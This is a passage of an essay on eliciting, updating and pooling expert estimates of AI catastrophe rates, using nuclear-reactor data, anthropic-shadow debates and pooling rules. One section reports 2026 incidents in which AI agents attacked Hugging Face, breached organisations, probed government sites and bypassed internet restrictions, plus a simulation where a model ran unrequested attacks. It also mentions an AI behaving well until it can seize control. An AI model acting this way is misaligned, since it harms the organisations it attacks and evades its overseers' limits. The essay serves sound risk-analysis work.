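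The years used to update the distribution also have to come after the expert gave it and involve comparable AI systems. An expert who gives a distribution in 2026 has already accounted for the lack of a catastrophe up to then, so updating on it again would count the same evidence twice. Years without a catastrophe with weak AI systems are little evidence about the rate for stronger ones unless the expert thinks it is the same for both.

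### What a precursor can stand in for

Catastrophes happen too rarely to provide the necessary counts, so risk analysts look for *precursor events*, which are lesser incidents or near misses that seem to share causes with the catastrophe and happen often enough to count. Beard and colleagues describe catastrophe-risk researcher Gordon Woo's argument for using near misses. Suppose asteroids of a certain size strike the Earth at a rate of 0.004 a year. A century of records then has a 67% chance of containing no strikes, in which case an estimate based on strikes alone would be too low. Asteroids that narrowly miss the Earth also provide information about the rate.

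If one ignores the Earth's gravity, asteroids in this example pass within ten Earth radii of the planet's centre a hundred times as often as they hit it, because a circle of that radius has a hundred times the area of the Earth's cross-section. A century would contain about 40 such passes. Dividing the count by 100 would usually give the strike rate per century to within about 15%, even if no asteroid hit the Earth in that century.

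This method depends on the factor of 100, which comes from geometry. In general, if precursors happen r times a year and each has a probability q of turning into a catastrophe, the catastrophe's rate is r × q. We can estimate r by counting precursors, but for AI, q has to come from another source, usually an expert.

Suppose an expert's 90% ranges for r and q each extend a factor of ten either side of the middle. If the two uncertainties are independent and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the range for the catastrophe's rate extends a factor of about 26 either way. Counting precursors for a few years could make r almost exact, but the range for the catastrophe's rate would still extend a factor of ten either way, because the uncertainty in q, which concerns how small incidents become large ones, would remain.

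Analysts can break q into further steps. Beard and colleagues mention Hellman's estimate for nuclear war, which multiplies the probabilities of four steps in an escalation like the Cuban missile crisis. They also describe two analyses of the risk that laboratory research on influenza would cause a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, a laboratory infection followed by a failure of biosecurity, but their probabilities differed by more than seven orders of magnitude, entirely because the analysts read the evidence for each step differently. Breaking an event into a chain of precursors therefore may not settle a disagreement. Beard and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes with a table of conditional probabilities for each, partly because they can include near misses and represent causes that several steps share. However, these networks require even more judgements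 from the person who builds them, and the result depends heavily on those judgements when evidence is sparse.

Using precursors also assumes that q stays constant. If each near miss leads to better safeguards, q falls, and a year with many near misses may leave the world safer than a year with few. If AI systems grow more capable, q may rise even if the number of near misses stays the same. A catastrophe may also have no precursors of the kind being counted. An AI system that behaves well until it can take control would cause no smaller incidents beforehand, so r × q would leave out this kind of catastrophe.

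### Unauthorised actions by AI agents in 2026

In 2026, AI companies began to disclose a type of incident that looks like a reasonable candidate for this check. In several cases, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) acted on real outside systems without permission during testing or training.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says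 Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Reuters, 2026) mentions a fourth Anthropic incident, disclosed by early September.

*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) describes another case at OpenAI, in which agents probed US government websites during the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in training reached an outside chatbot despite restrictions on its internet access.

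Counting each breached organisation once, and the probing of government sites once, gives seven incidents. Other ways of counting are just as defensible, but 700 agents joined the single attack on Hugging Face, and if each were a separate event, three days in July would dominate the total. The agents were also in contact with one another, so their actions were far from independent. An elicitor has to choose the unit before asking anyone for a rate, and "one organisation whose systems an agent entered or probed without permission" would be a better unit than "one agent".

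Suppose all seven incidents fell in the six months from April to September, and two forecasters had each expected two a year. The first was very unsure (a gamma distribution with a shape of 1 and a rate parameter of 0.5), and the second was more confident (a shape of 4 and a rate parameter of 2). After seven incidents in half a year, the first forecaster's mean rises to 8 a year and the second's to 4.4. The record is also about six times as likely under the first forecaster's distribution as under the second's. It would take almost nine centuries of quiet years to separate A from B as clearly, so for events as frequent as these, one can check the spread as well as the mean.

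The count is incomplete, however. Somebody who checked the public record at the end of June would have found none of the breaches that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, and would have concluded that few incidents happened in the spring. Even now, the seven incidents come from only two companies. Other developers may have had no incidents, not looked for them, or not disclosed them. If companies disclose only half of their incidents, six months of records count as three months of observation, and the first forecaster's updated mean should be 10.7 a year instead of 8. An expert who is unsure of the fraction should give a distribution for it too.

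Years are also a poor measure of exposure. After the September incident, OpenAI said it would pause much of the work in which its most capable models use tools, so fewer incidents in October might only mean that fewer agents were running. A rate per million hours of agent activity would account for this, but outsiders can't calculate one unless companies publish the hours.

The rate probably differs between models as well. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports an experiment that Britain's AI Security Institute ran entirely in simulation, with OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse switched off. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%. An expert who assumed that GPT-6 Astra had the earlier model's rate would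 have underestimated it by a factor of nearly five. Such experiments provide the many outcomes from the same source that Ahdritz and colleagues need, although a simulation without safeguards may not resemble ordinary use.

None of this constrains q much. Seven incidents without a global catastrophe would be unsurprising whether the probability of escalation were one in a billion or one in a hundred. At the usual 95% confidence level, they rule out only values above 35%. If the count continues for ten years, experts will know the rate of unauthorised actions well, but they will still have to judge how likely each one is to escalate into a catastrophe.

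### Core damage in nuclear reactors

Nuclear power is one of the few fields in which experts estimated the rate of a rare disaster in advance and enough have since occurred to check the estimate. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Reactor Safety Study, which calculated the probability of a core meltdown from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. The study estimated about one meltdown in 20,000 years of reactor operation. Four years later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

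Since then, the world's power reactors have brought the total to roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five reactors have had severe core meltdowns: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. The predicted number for that much operation is one. A single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so the five meltdowns came from three accidents. The probability of three or more events when one is expected is 8%, which counts against the prediction but doesn't refute it. If the five meltdowns had been independent, the evidence against the prediction would be much stronger, since the probability of five or more is about 0.4%.

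The choice of reactors matters just as much. The study analysed two American plants, and Chernobyl had a very different design. American reactors have run for a combined total of about 5,000 years, with one meltdown. At a rate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the probability of at least one meltdown by now is 22%, so the study's estimate fits the American record reasonably well. Counting the lesser episodes of melted fuel at early and experimental reactors would make the fit worse.

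The worldwide record can also show how much stating a spread would have helped. Suppose one expert in 1975 had been certain that the rate was one accident in 20,000 reactor-years, and another had given a gamma distribution with the same mean and a shape of 1. After three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years, the first expert's estimate would not have changed, and the second's would have doubled to one in 10,000. An expert as unsure as B, with a shape of 0.1, would have moved to about one in 7,100, close to the observed rate of one in 6,700.

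This check took half a century and several hundred reactors, and the estimated rate is still rough. Three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years are compatible, at the 95% level, with any rate from one per 32,000 reactor-years to one per 2,300. A comparable test for AI catastrophe would require many separate systems, each able to cause a catastrophe that left the others running.

Besides meltdowns, the regulator examines lesser incidents at American reactors and calculates the probability that each would have led to core damage. AI researchers lack this probability, q. Reactor engineers can calculate it because they know which pumps and valves remained between the incident and a meltdown, and roughly how often each fails. Nobody has similar information about what stood between the Hugging Face attack and something much worse.

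### Whether survival is evidence

Reactor engineers could have observed more meltdowns than they did, but no one could ever find human extinction in the historical record. Some researchers have concluded that the absence of extinction from the record is therefore worthless as evidence.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, develop the argument for natural disasters such as eruptions of supervolcanoes. Let P be the chance of such a disaster in some period and Q the chance that humanity survives if it happens. For people who exist afterwards, the probability that the disaster happened is

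PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

In their example, P is 50% and Q is 10%, so survivors would estimate the chance from their record as one in eleven. The true chance is 5.5 times as high. Survivors cannot observe the histories in which everyone died, which are the "shadow" in the paper's title. The factor by which survivors underestimate the chance grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues say we should have "no confidence" in historical estimates for events that would certainly wipe us out.

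Tegmark and Bostrom made a related argument in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005). Every observer must find that their own species has survived, so Tegmark and Bostrom based their estimate on when the Earth formed rather than on how long it has survived. If catastrophes sterilised planets very often, most observers would live on planets that formed early, because few planets would escape for long. The Earth formed rather late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang, so they concluded that such catastrophes strike a habitable planet at most about once in a billion years.

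Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on whether they could easily have had different evidence. He imagines Jack, who lives in a late generation on Earth and knows Q but not P. Jack learns from the geological record that eruptions occurred before a fraction f of the generations so far, and wonders whether P is close to f.

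The probability of any particular history with k eruptions in n generations, all of them survived, is

Pᵏ (1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × Qᵏ

The survival factor Qᵏ does not contain P, so it cancels when Jack compares candidate values of P. The remaining formula is the one for a coin that lands heads k times in n tosses, so Jack should estimate P just as he would estimate the coin's bias.

If ten eruptions occur in 110 generations, their frequency is one in eleven. If P is also one in eleven, the probability of ten eruptions is about 13%. If P is a half, that probability is less than one in a billion billion, even before accounting for the chance that anyone survived them. Any survivors would probably still find a frequency near one in eleven if P were a half, but there would almost never be any. According to Thomas, the argument for the shadow includes what survivors would see but omits how improbable it was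 that anyone would survive. Taken together, these two facts cancel out, so the historical frequency is a fair guide.

The opposing intuition comes from cases such as fishing with a wide-meshed net. Someone whose net has six-inch holes learns nothing about small fish from catching only large ones. Thomas points out that this depends on why the holes are that size. If a careful person designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that the pond contains no small fish. Similarly, Jack's existence in a late generation is evidence that fatal eruptions are rare.

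He also introduces Jill, who watches the Earth from Mars, where there are no eruptions. She could have seen humanity die out, so its survival is clearly evidence for her. Jack and Jill can share all their knowledge of the Earth's history. They would then differ only in that he can say "I am Jack" and she can say "I am Jill", and it is hard to see how that could be evidence about volcanoes.

The reply depends on Thomas's explicit but contested assumption that in ordinary circumstances, when people know who they are, they should match their beliefs to known chances. Some philosophers instead start from an imaginary state in which a person doesn't know which of the world's people they are, and adjust for the number of people each theory predicts. On some versions of that view, learning that one is Jill favours theories with fewer people, which changes even Jill's reasoning about the Earth. Thomas's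 position seems better for an elicitor, because the alternative would make ordinary estimates of a coin's bias depend on whether the tosses affect population size.

The dispute affects estimates of natural extinction risk. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, treat humanity's whole past as a series of years without extinction at a constant annual rate of risk. Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. The probability of surviving that long is about 10% at a rate of one in 87,000 a year, and about one in a million at one in 14,000. They conclude that the natural rate is almost certainly below one in 14,000 and probably below one in 87,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the probable limit to one in 870,000.

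Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much selection could affect the limits on the extinction rate. They supposed that, after humans appeared, some further step, such as language or science, was necessary before anyone could study the past. If that step occurs at random, the limits at most double, however improbable the step. This is because, at a high extinction rate, the few humans who reached the step would have done so quickly and would look back on a short history. The limits fail only if the step takes a fixed time of nearly 200,000 years, which they consider implausible.

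Thomas thinks even that exception is a mistake. In the adjusted calculation, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume that humanity survived long enough to produce observers, and count only the years after that as evidence. Thomas argues that the earlier survival is evidence too, and when he includes it, the adjustment disappears and the original limits return. He finds the same problem in the argument from the Earth's age. Tegmark and Bostrom's method excludes, with 95% confidence, sterilising events more frequent than one in 2.5 billion years. Simply counting survival since the Big Bang excludes anything more frequent than one in 4.5 billion years. Their limit is weaker because the method, designed to avoid the supposed bias, also leaves out some of the evidence.

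For AI, the dispute over whether survival counts as evidence matters only for extinction. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave plenty of people to record it, so its absence from the record is ordinary evidence on either view. For extinction, the relevant record is very short. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues warn that their limits don't extend to dangers our ancestors never faced. Humanity has lived with ChatGPT and its successors for almost four years. If survival does count as evidence, the probability of surviving that long is 96% at a hazard rate of 1% a year and 67% at 10% a year.

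## Combining experts and reporting the result

An elicitation normally produces one distribution over the rate for each expert, but the people who paid for it want a single answer. Choosing a different rule for combining the distributions can change that answer as much as replacing an expert.

### The linear pool

The simplest rule is the *linear pool*, a weighted average of the experts' distributions. If fᵢ(λ) is expert i's distribution over the hazard rate λ, and the weights wᵢ add up to one, the pool is

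f(λ) = w₁f₁(λ) + w₂f₂(λ) + …

One way to read this is that one of the experts has the right distribution, and wᵢ is the probability that it is expert i. Since an event probability is itself an average over the distribution, the pooled event probability is the same weighted average of the experts' own:

P(T) = w₁P₁(T) + w₂P₂(T) + …

Over a hundred years, expert A gives a probability of 50% and expert B gives 21%, so pooling them with equal weights gives 36%. Asking A and B only for their hundred-year probabilities and averaging them would give the same figure, so the distributions don't change the pooled probability for a single date.

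The experts' weights change as time passes. Expert A gave a 50% probability to a first century without a catastrophe, and expert B gave it 79%. If no catastrophe occurs in that century, Bayes' rule multiplies each expert's weight by the probability they gave. After rescaling, the equal weights become 39% for A and 61% for B. The pooled distribution moves towards B's, which puts more probability on very low rates, and gives a 17% probability of a catastrophe in the second century. If the elicitor updated A and B separately and averaged them equally again, the result would be 20%.

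This reweighting is slow. After ten quiet years, B's weight is still just under 51%. The pooled mean rate has fallen from 1% a year to 0.70%, but nearly all of that drop comes from B lowering their own estimate.

The weights need some justification. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) mentions several options, including letting the decision-maker choose the weights, basing them on a ranking of the experts, and, as Roger Cooke proposed, testing the experts first and weighting them by how calibrated and informative their answers were. Nobody can run such a test on AI catastrophes, so equal weights are the usual fallback. Forecasts of lesser AI incidents could eventually provide a better basis for the weights.

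### The logarithmic pool

The *logarithmic pool* multiplies the distributions instead of adding them, with the weights as exponents:

f(λ) ∝ f₁(λ)^w₁ × f₂(λ)^w₂ × …

The sign ∝ means that the result still has to be rescaled so that the total probability is one. Pooling two gamma distributions this way gives another gamma distribution, whose shape and rate parameters are the weighted averages of the originals. Pooling A (shape 1, rate parameter 100) and B (shape 0.1, rate parameter 10) with equal weights gives a shape of 0.55 and a rate parameter of 55.

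| Distribution | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | In the second century, if the first is quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 9.1% | 50% | 33% |
| Expert B | 6.7% | 21% | 6.3% |
| Equal linear pool | 7.9% | 36% | 17% |
| Equal logarithmic pool | 8.8% | 43% | 24% |

The logarithmic pool gives more weight to rates that both experts find credible. B puts a lot of probability on rates close to zero, which A considers very unlikely, so the pool gives those rates little probability and ends up nearer to A.

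Statisticians like the logarithmic pool mainly because it is *externally Bayesian*, which *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (2016) defines as giving the same result whether updating happens before or after pooling. A quiet century adds 100 to each expert's rate parameter and to the pool's, so the 24% in the table is the same either way. *Information from coincidences* (2026) calls this property intuitively appealing. It holds only if the experts agree on how probable the evidence is at each candidate rate, and experts who disagree about whether today's incidents are evidence about a catastrophe do not meet that condition. The logarithmic pool's weights also stay the same whatever happens, so it never comes to favor the more accurate expert. The change in the linear pool's weights looks like a defect by the externally Bayesian standard, but it is desirable if one of the experts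 might simply be right.

The logarithmic pool has two more practical problems. First, if A's curve gives no probability to a rate of exactly zero, the pool gives it none either, even if B decides that there is an even chance of no danger at all. A then rules out that possibility for both of them without ever discussing it. Second, the result depends on when the elicitor pools. Pooling A's and B's distributions and then calculating the event probability gives 43% over a century, but pooling their two event probabilities, by taking the geometric mean of the odds, gives 34%. The linear pool gives 36% both ways. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* cites a theorem that only linear pools keep any unanimous answer and make the pooled probability of an event depend only on the experts' probabilities for that event.

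*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) cites studies in which logarithmic pooling performed very well on real data. But the choice between logarithmic and linear pooling matters most when an expert gives a very low answer, and few data sets can test such answers. In that paper's example, one expert gives 0.1% and another gives 50%. Their logarithmic pool is about 3%, while their linear pool, the plain average, is 25%. The linear pool seems the better default for a catastrophe rate because it is easier to see where its answer comes from.

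### What medians and geometric means leave out

Suppose eleven of twelve experts put the rate at 0.001% a year and the twelfth puts it at 1%. The arithmetic mean is 0.084%, the geometric mean is 0.0018% and the median is 0.001%.

The median does not depend on how high the twelfth expert's answer is. The geometric mean does, but it averages orders of magnitude, so very low answers can cancel out high ones. If one of the eleven experts who already thought the danger negligible changed their answer to one in a trillion, the geometric mean would fall to about a quarter of its value, while the arithmetic mean would hardly change.

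The medians for separate periods also don't necessarily sum to the median for the whole period. If one expert expects a 10% risk in the coming decade and none in the next, a second expects the reverse, and a third expects no risk in either, the median is zero for each decade but 10% for the twenty years together.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to choose between these averages in its study of pipe breaks. The analysts varied the shape of the distributions, the correlations, the correction for overconfidence and the method of combining the experts, and the group's estimates were most sensitive to the method of combining. Geometric means were close to the panel's medians and fitted operating experience, while arithmetic means and mixtures gave significantly higher results. At a public meeting, NRC staff said the study used the geometric mean so that one panellist's extremely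 high or low value would not dominate the result.

That worry is reasonable, because in the example of the twelve experts, 99% of the mean comes from one person. But if that person really has a one in twelve chance of being right, the mean is correct and the geometric mean leaves out most of the risk. If they don't, perhaps because hardly any experts outside the panel share their view, the elicitor should give their answer a smaller weight and report it. Other people can then dispute that weight. A geometric mean reduces the influence of every high answer without anyone having to defend the decision.

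### Disagreement is not one expert's uncertainty

A and B would give almost the same answer to a direct question about the coming year, but both are very unsure of the rate. B would not be surprised if it were a hundred times lower or ten times higher. An analyst who used the spread between experts to measure uncertainty about the rate would wrongly conclude that it is known almost exactly. The spread can also overstate how unsure the experts are. If one is certain the rate is 0.1% a year and another is certain it is 2%, the spread is wide, but neither would change their estimate after fifty years without a catastrophe.

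*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, an article about a model built with Lumina's decision-analysis software, makes this difference clear. The model uses the steps to catastrophe from Joe Carlsmith's report, and fits a curve to the probabilities that several reviewers of the report gave for each step. The article calls the result a second-order distribution and says that it represents the variation among experts. In one version, about 10% of experts would put the probability of catastrophe above 17%, and about 5% would put it above 27%. Readers can also apply the same spread to their own estimates. They may have nothing better to use, but the spread measures disagreement among other people and isn't evidence of how unsure the readers are.

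The median of this distribution is hard to interpret. As the model adds spread to each of Carlsmith's own estimates, the median probability of catastrophe falls from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly changes. The article calls the apparent fall in risk an illusion. If the model were instead built from things that all have to go right for humanity to survive, the same spread would raise the median risk. The article recommends using the mean for decisions, for the same reason as with a single expert's distribution.

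The model also treats the steps as independent, so it can combine one reviewer's answer to the first step with another's answer to the second. SaferAI avoids this in its cyberattack models. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, each run of the simulation picks one expert at random, with equal probability, and takes every parameter from that expert. Over thousands of runs, this produces an equal linear pool of the experts' complete models.

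Suppose one expert expects 100 attacks a year with a 1% success rate, and another expects 1,000 attacks with a 0.1% success rate. Both expect one successful attack a year. If the simulation picked each parameter separately, a quarter of its runs would combine 1,000 attacks with a 1% success rate, giving ten successful attacks. The average over all runs would be about three times what either expert expects. Mixing the experts' parameters can also lower the estimate, as it did in the survey behind the "Dissolving" essay.

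Shaffer and Voicu (2026), in *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard*, combine security specialists' opinions of how well a company's defences work into a mixture, which preserves the specialists' disagreement. Their model then reduces the mixture to one cautious value to calculate a daily hazard rate, and so loses that information. They find the single value adequate for ranking which software flaws to fix first, but a forecast over fifty years would need the whole distribution.

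### Sceptics and worriers 250-fold apart

Sometimes experts disagree so much that pooling their estimates is of little use. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports on the adversarial collaboration that followed the 2022 tournament. In April and May 2023, eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and eleven people concerned about AI spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Some of the change was unrelated to the arguments, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention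 to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Disagreement about whether powerful AI will arrive this century doesn't seem to explain it either, because both groups gave that about a 90% chance.

An equal linear pool of the two starting medians gives 12.6%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.8%, but neither group believes either figure. Waiting would also do little to settle the disagreement, because if humanity reached 2100 safely, the weight on the sceptics would rise only from 50% to 57%.

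Penn (2026), in *bayprior*, a description of software for clinical trials, suggests measuring how much the experts' distributions overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, before pooling them. If the overlap is low, pooling may hide a real disagreement, which is better reported separately. A and B score 0.65 on this measure. Rosenberg and colleagues collected single probabilities, so we can't tell whether the two groups' distributions would overlap. A sceptic who said 0.1% could have been confident that the rate was tiny, or could have thought that a high rate was possible but very unlikely.

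The groups were much closer about the next thousand years. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant 40%, to a broader set of outcomes that included a halving of the population or very low well-being because of AI. As constant rates, the final forecasts for 2100 are about 0.0016% a year for the sceptics and 0.29% for the concerned group, while the thousand-year forecasts are 0.036% and 0.051%. The broader definition must explain part of the narrower gap. But Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it more evenly over the millennium. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how the rate changes over time, which a report giving only the probability by 2100 would not show.

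### What to report

A single pooled probability gives readers too little information, but a long list of alternatives is not much more useful. When the analysts of the pipe-break study first presented their results, they declined to recommend the baseline or any of the sensitivity analyses. In a letter published by the NRC (2004), its reactor-safety advisers objected that this put an "extraordinary burden" on users who knew little about combining expert opinions. They wanted one composite distribution that represented what the expert community knew.

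A reasonable compromise is to name one main result, show what it depends on, and publish each expert's distribution so that others can pool them differently. The main part of such a report for A and B could look like this.

| What to report | Equal linear pool of A and B |
|---|---|
| Probability within 1, 10, 25 and 50 years | 0.97%, 7.9%, 16%, 25% |
| The experts' own answers for 50 years | A 33%, B 16% |
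| Yearly rate: median and 95th percentile | 0.30%, 3.8% |
| Yearly rate: mean | 1% |
| Assumed shape over time | fixed but unknown |
| 50-year probability if the rate doubles every ten years instead | 57% |
| Mean rate after ten quiet years | 0.70% |
| Mean rate after a catastrophe in the first year that leaves others possible | 5.8% |

The report also needs to define the event and give the date of the answers and the conditions under which they hold. The table omits the 5th percentile because it only reflects the formula for B's curve. Reporting it as "below one in a million" would be more honest.

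The report needs to give several horizons because readers will otherwise extrapolate, probably by compounding. It should include both the mean and the median because the gap between them shows how much of the risk comes from rates that the experts think unlikely. It also has to state the assumed shape because this can affect the result more than anything else in the table, as the jump from 25% to 57% shows.

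The last two rows describe evidence that may not come for decades, so each expert should also name a result that could arrive sooner and say what their rate would be afterwards. A useful entry would be "If this method of controlling AI systems fails on the next generation of models, I would go from 0.7% to 3%." Other people can check whether the method failed and whether the expert then changed their rate as they said they would.

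### Belief and plausibility

Lohn proposes that experts report three numbers instead of a distribution. In his brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, experts divide their confidence into three parts that add up to one, written [C, N, I]. C is how certain they are, on the evidence, that the catastrophe will happen, N is how certain they are that it won't, and I is ignorance. *Belief* in the catastrophe is C, and its *plausibility* is 1 − N, which is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. Lohn calculates the probability from the evidence alone, as C/(C + N).

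The concerned group's 25% could come from the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0], in which case belief, plausibility and probability are all 25%, and the expert claims to know everything relevant. It could also come from [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. The probability is still 25% (0.001/0.004), but belief is only 0.1% and plausibility is 99.7%, because this expert has hardly any evidence either way. Lohn shows that the two groups could even have the same belief in catastrophe. A sceptic with [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gets a probability of 0.1%, and a concerned participant with [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gets 25%. They would disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe and about how much they don't know.

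A decision-maker who sees the second of the 25% triplets learns something useful that a bare 25% would hide: the probability rests on almost nothing, and research might be worth more than an immediate ban. But the triplet doesn't show when the danger comes or how it should change. Suppose two experts both give 25% for the next 25 years. One is certain of a fixed rate of 1.15% a year. The other is very unsure (a gamma distribution with a shape of 0.23 and a rate parameter of 10), so their mean rate is 2.3% now and would be 1.15% after ten quiet years. A regulator can see from these distributions that the second expert thinks the coming year is about twice as dangerous as the first does, and that the second expert would learn a lot from waiting while the first would learn nothing.

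Triplets are also difficult to combine. Lohn gives an example in which two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's judgment is ignorance, their combined belief is 32% and plausibility is 100%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, two standard methods give different results. Dempster's rule gives 4.2% for both belief and plausibility, while Yager's rule gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. An equal linear pool of 15% and 20% is 17.5%. Dempster's rule gives a lower figure than either expert because it treats them as independent sources of evidence against the catastrophe, which is rarely true of people who have read the same papers. Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling for experts who share their evidence, and calls the variety of rules and their sometimes strange results an important shortcoming. SaferAI's *A Methodology for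 Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that these methods represent ignorance cleanly, but uses probability networks instead, partly because calculating with the alternatives can be demanding.

### The Bayesian reply and its limits

A Bayesian would answer that the width of a distribution already expresses ignorance, as it did for the familiar coin and the stranger's, and that a decision needs one number anyway. Suppose a safeguard would certainly prevent the catastrophe and costs 5% of the damage. It is worth buying at the plausibility of 99.7% but not at the belief of 0.1%, so the regulator still needs a rule for arriving at one number. Lohn's formula gives 25%, but splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes gives 49.9% from the same triplet.

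This reply is convincing about decisions but weaker about what experts know, because no single distribution represents complete ignorance. Suppose an expert can say only that the rate is somewhere between 0.001% and 10% a year. The mean is 5% a year if the elicitor spreads the probability evenly over the rates, but 1.1% if it is spread evenly over the factors of ten, and nothing the expert said favours either choice. Lohn's complaint that distributions impose a rarely justified structure applies here, as it did when two curves through the same percentiles gave B very different means.

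The triplet has the same difficulty, since an expert who can't choose between 1% and 5% can hardly tell an ignorance of 0.996 from one of 0.99. Changing the second triplet from [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] to [0.001, 0.001, 0.998] would double its probability to 50%. Lohn accepts that belief and plausibility, like probability, are attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and says his main aim is clearer communication, not accuracy.

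His proposal is most useful as two extra questions. Besides asking for the distribution, the elicitor can ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't, and print the answers in words next to the numbers. If an expert says there is almost no evidence either way, the elicitor should fit several curves to that expert's percentiles and report the resulting range of event probabilities.
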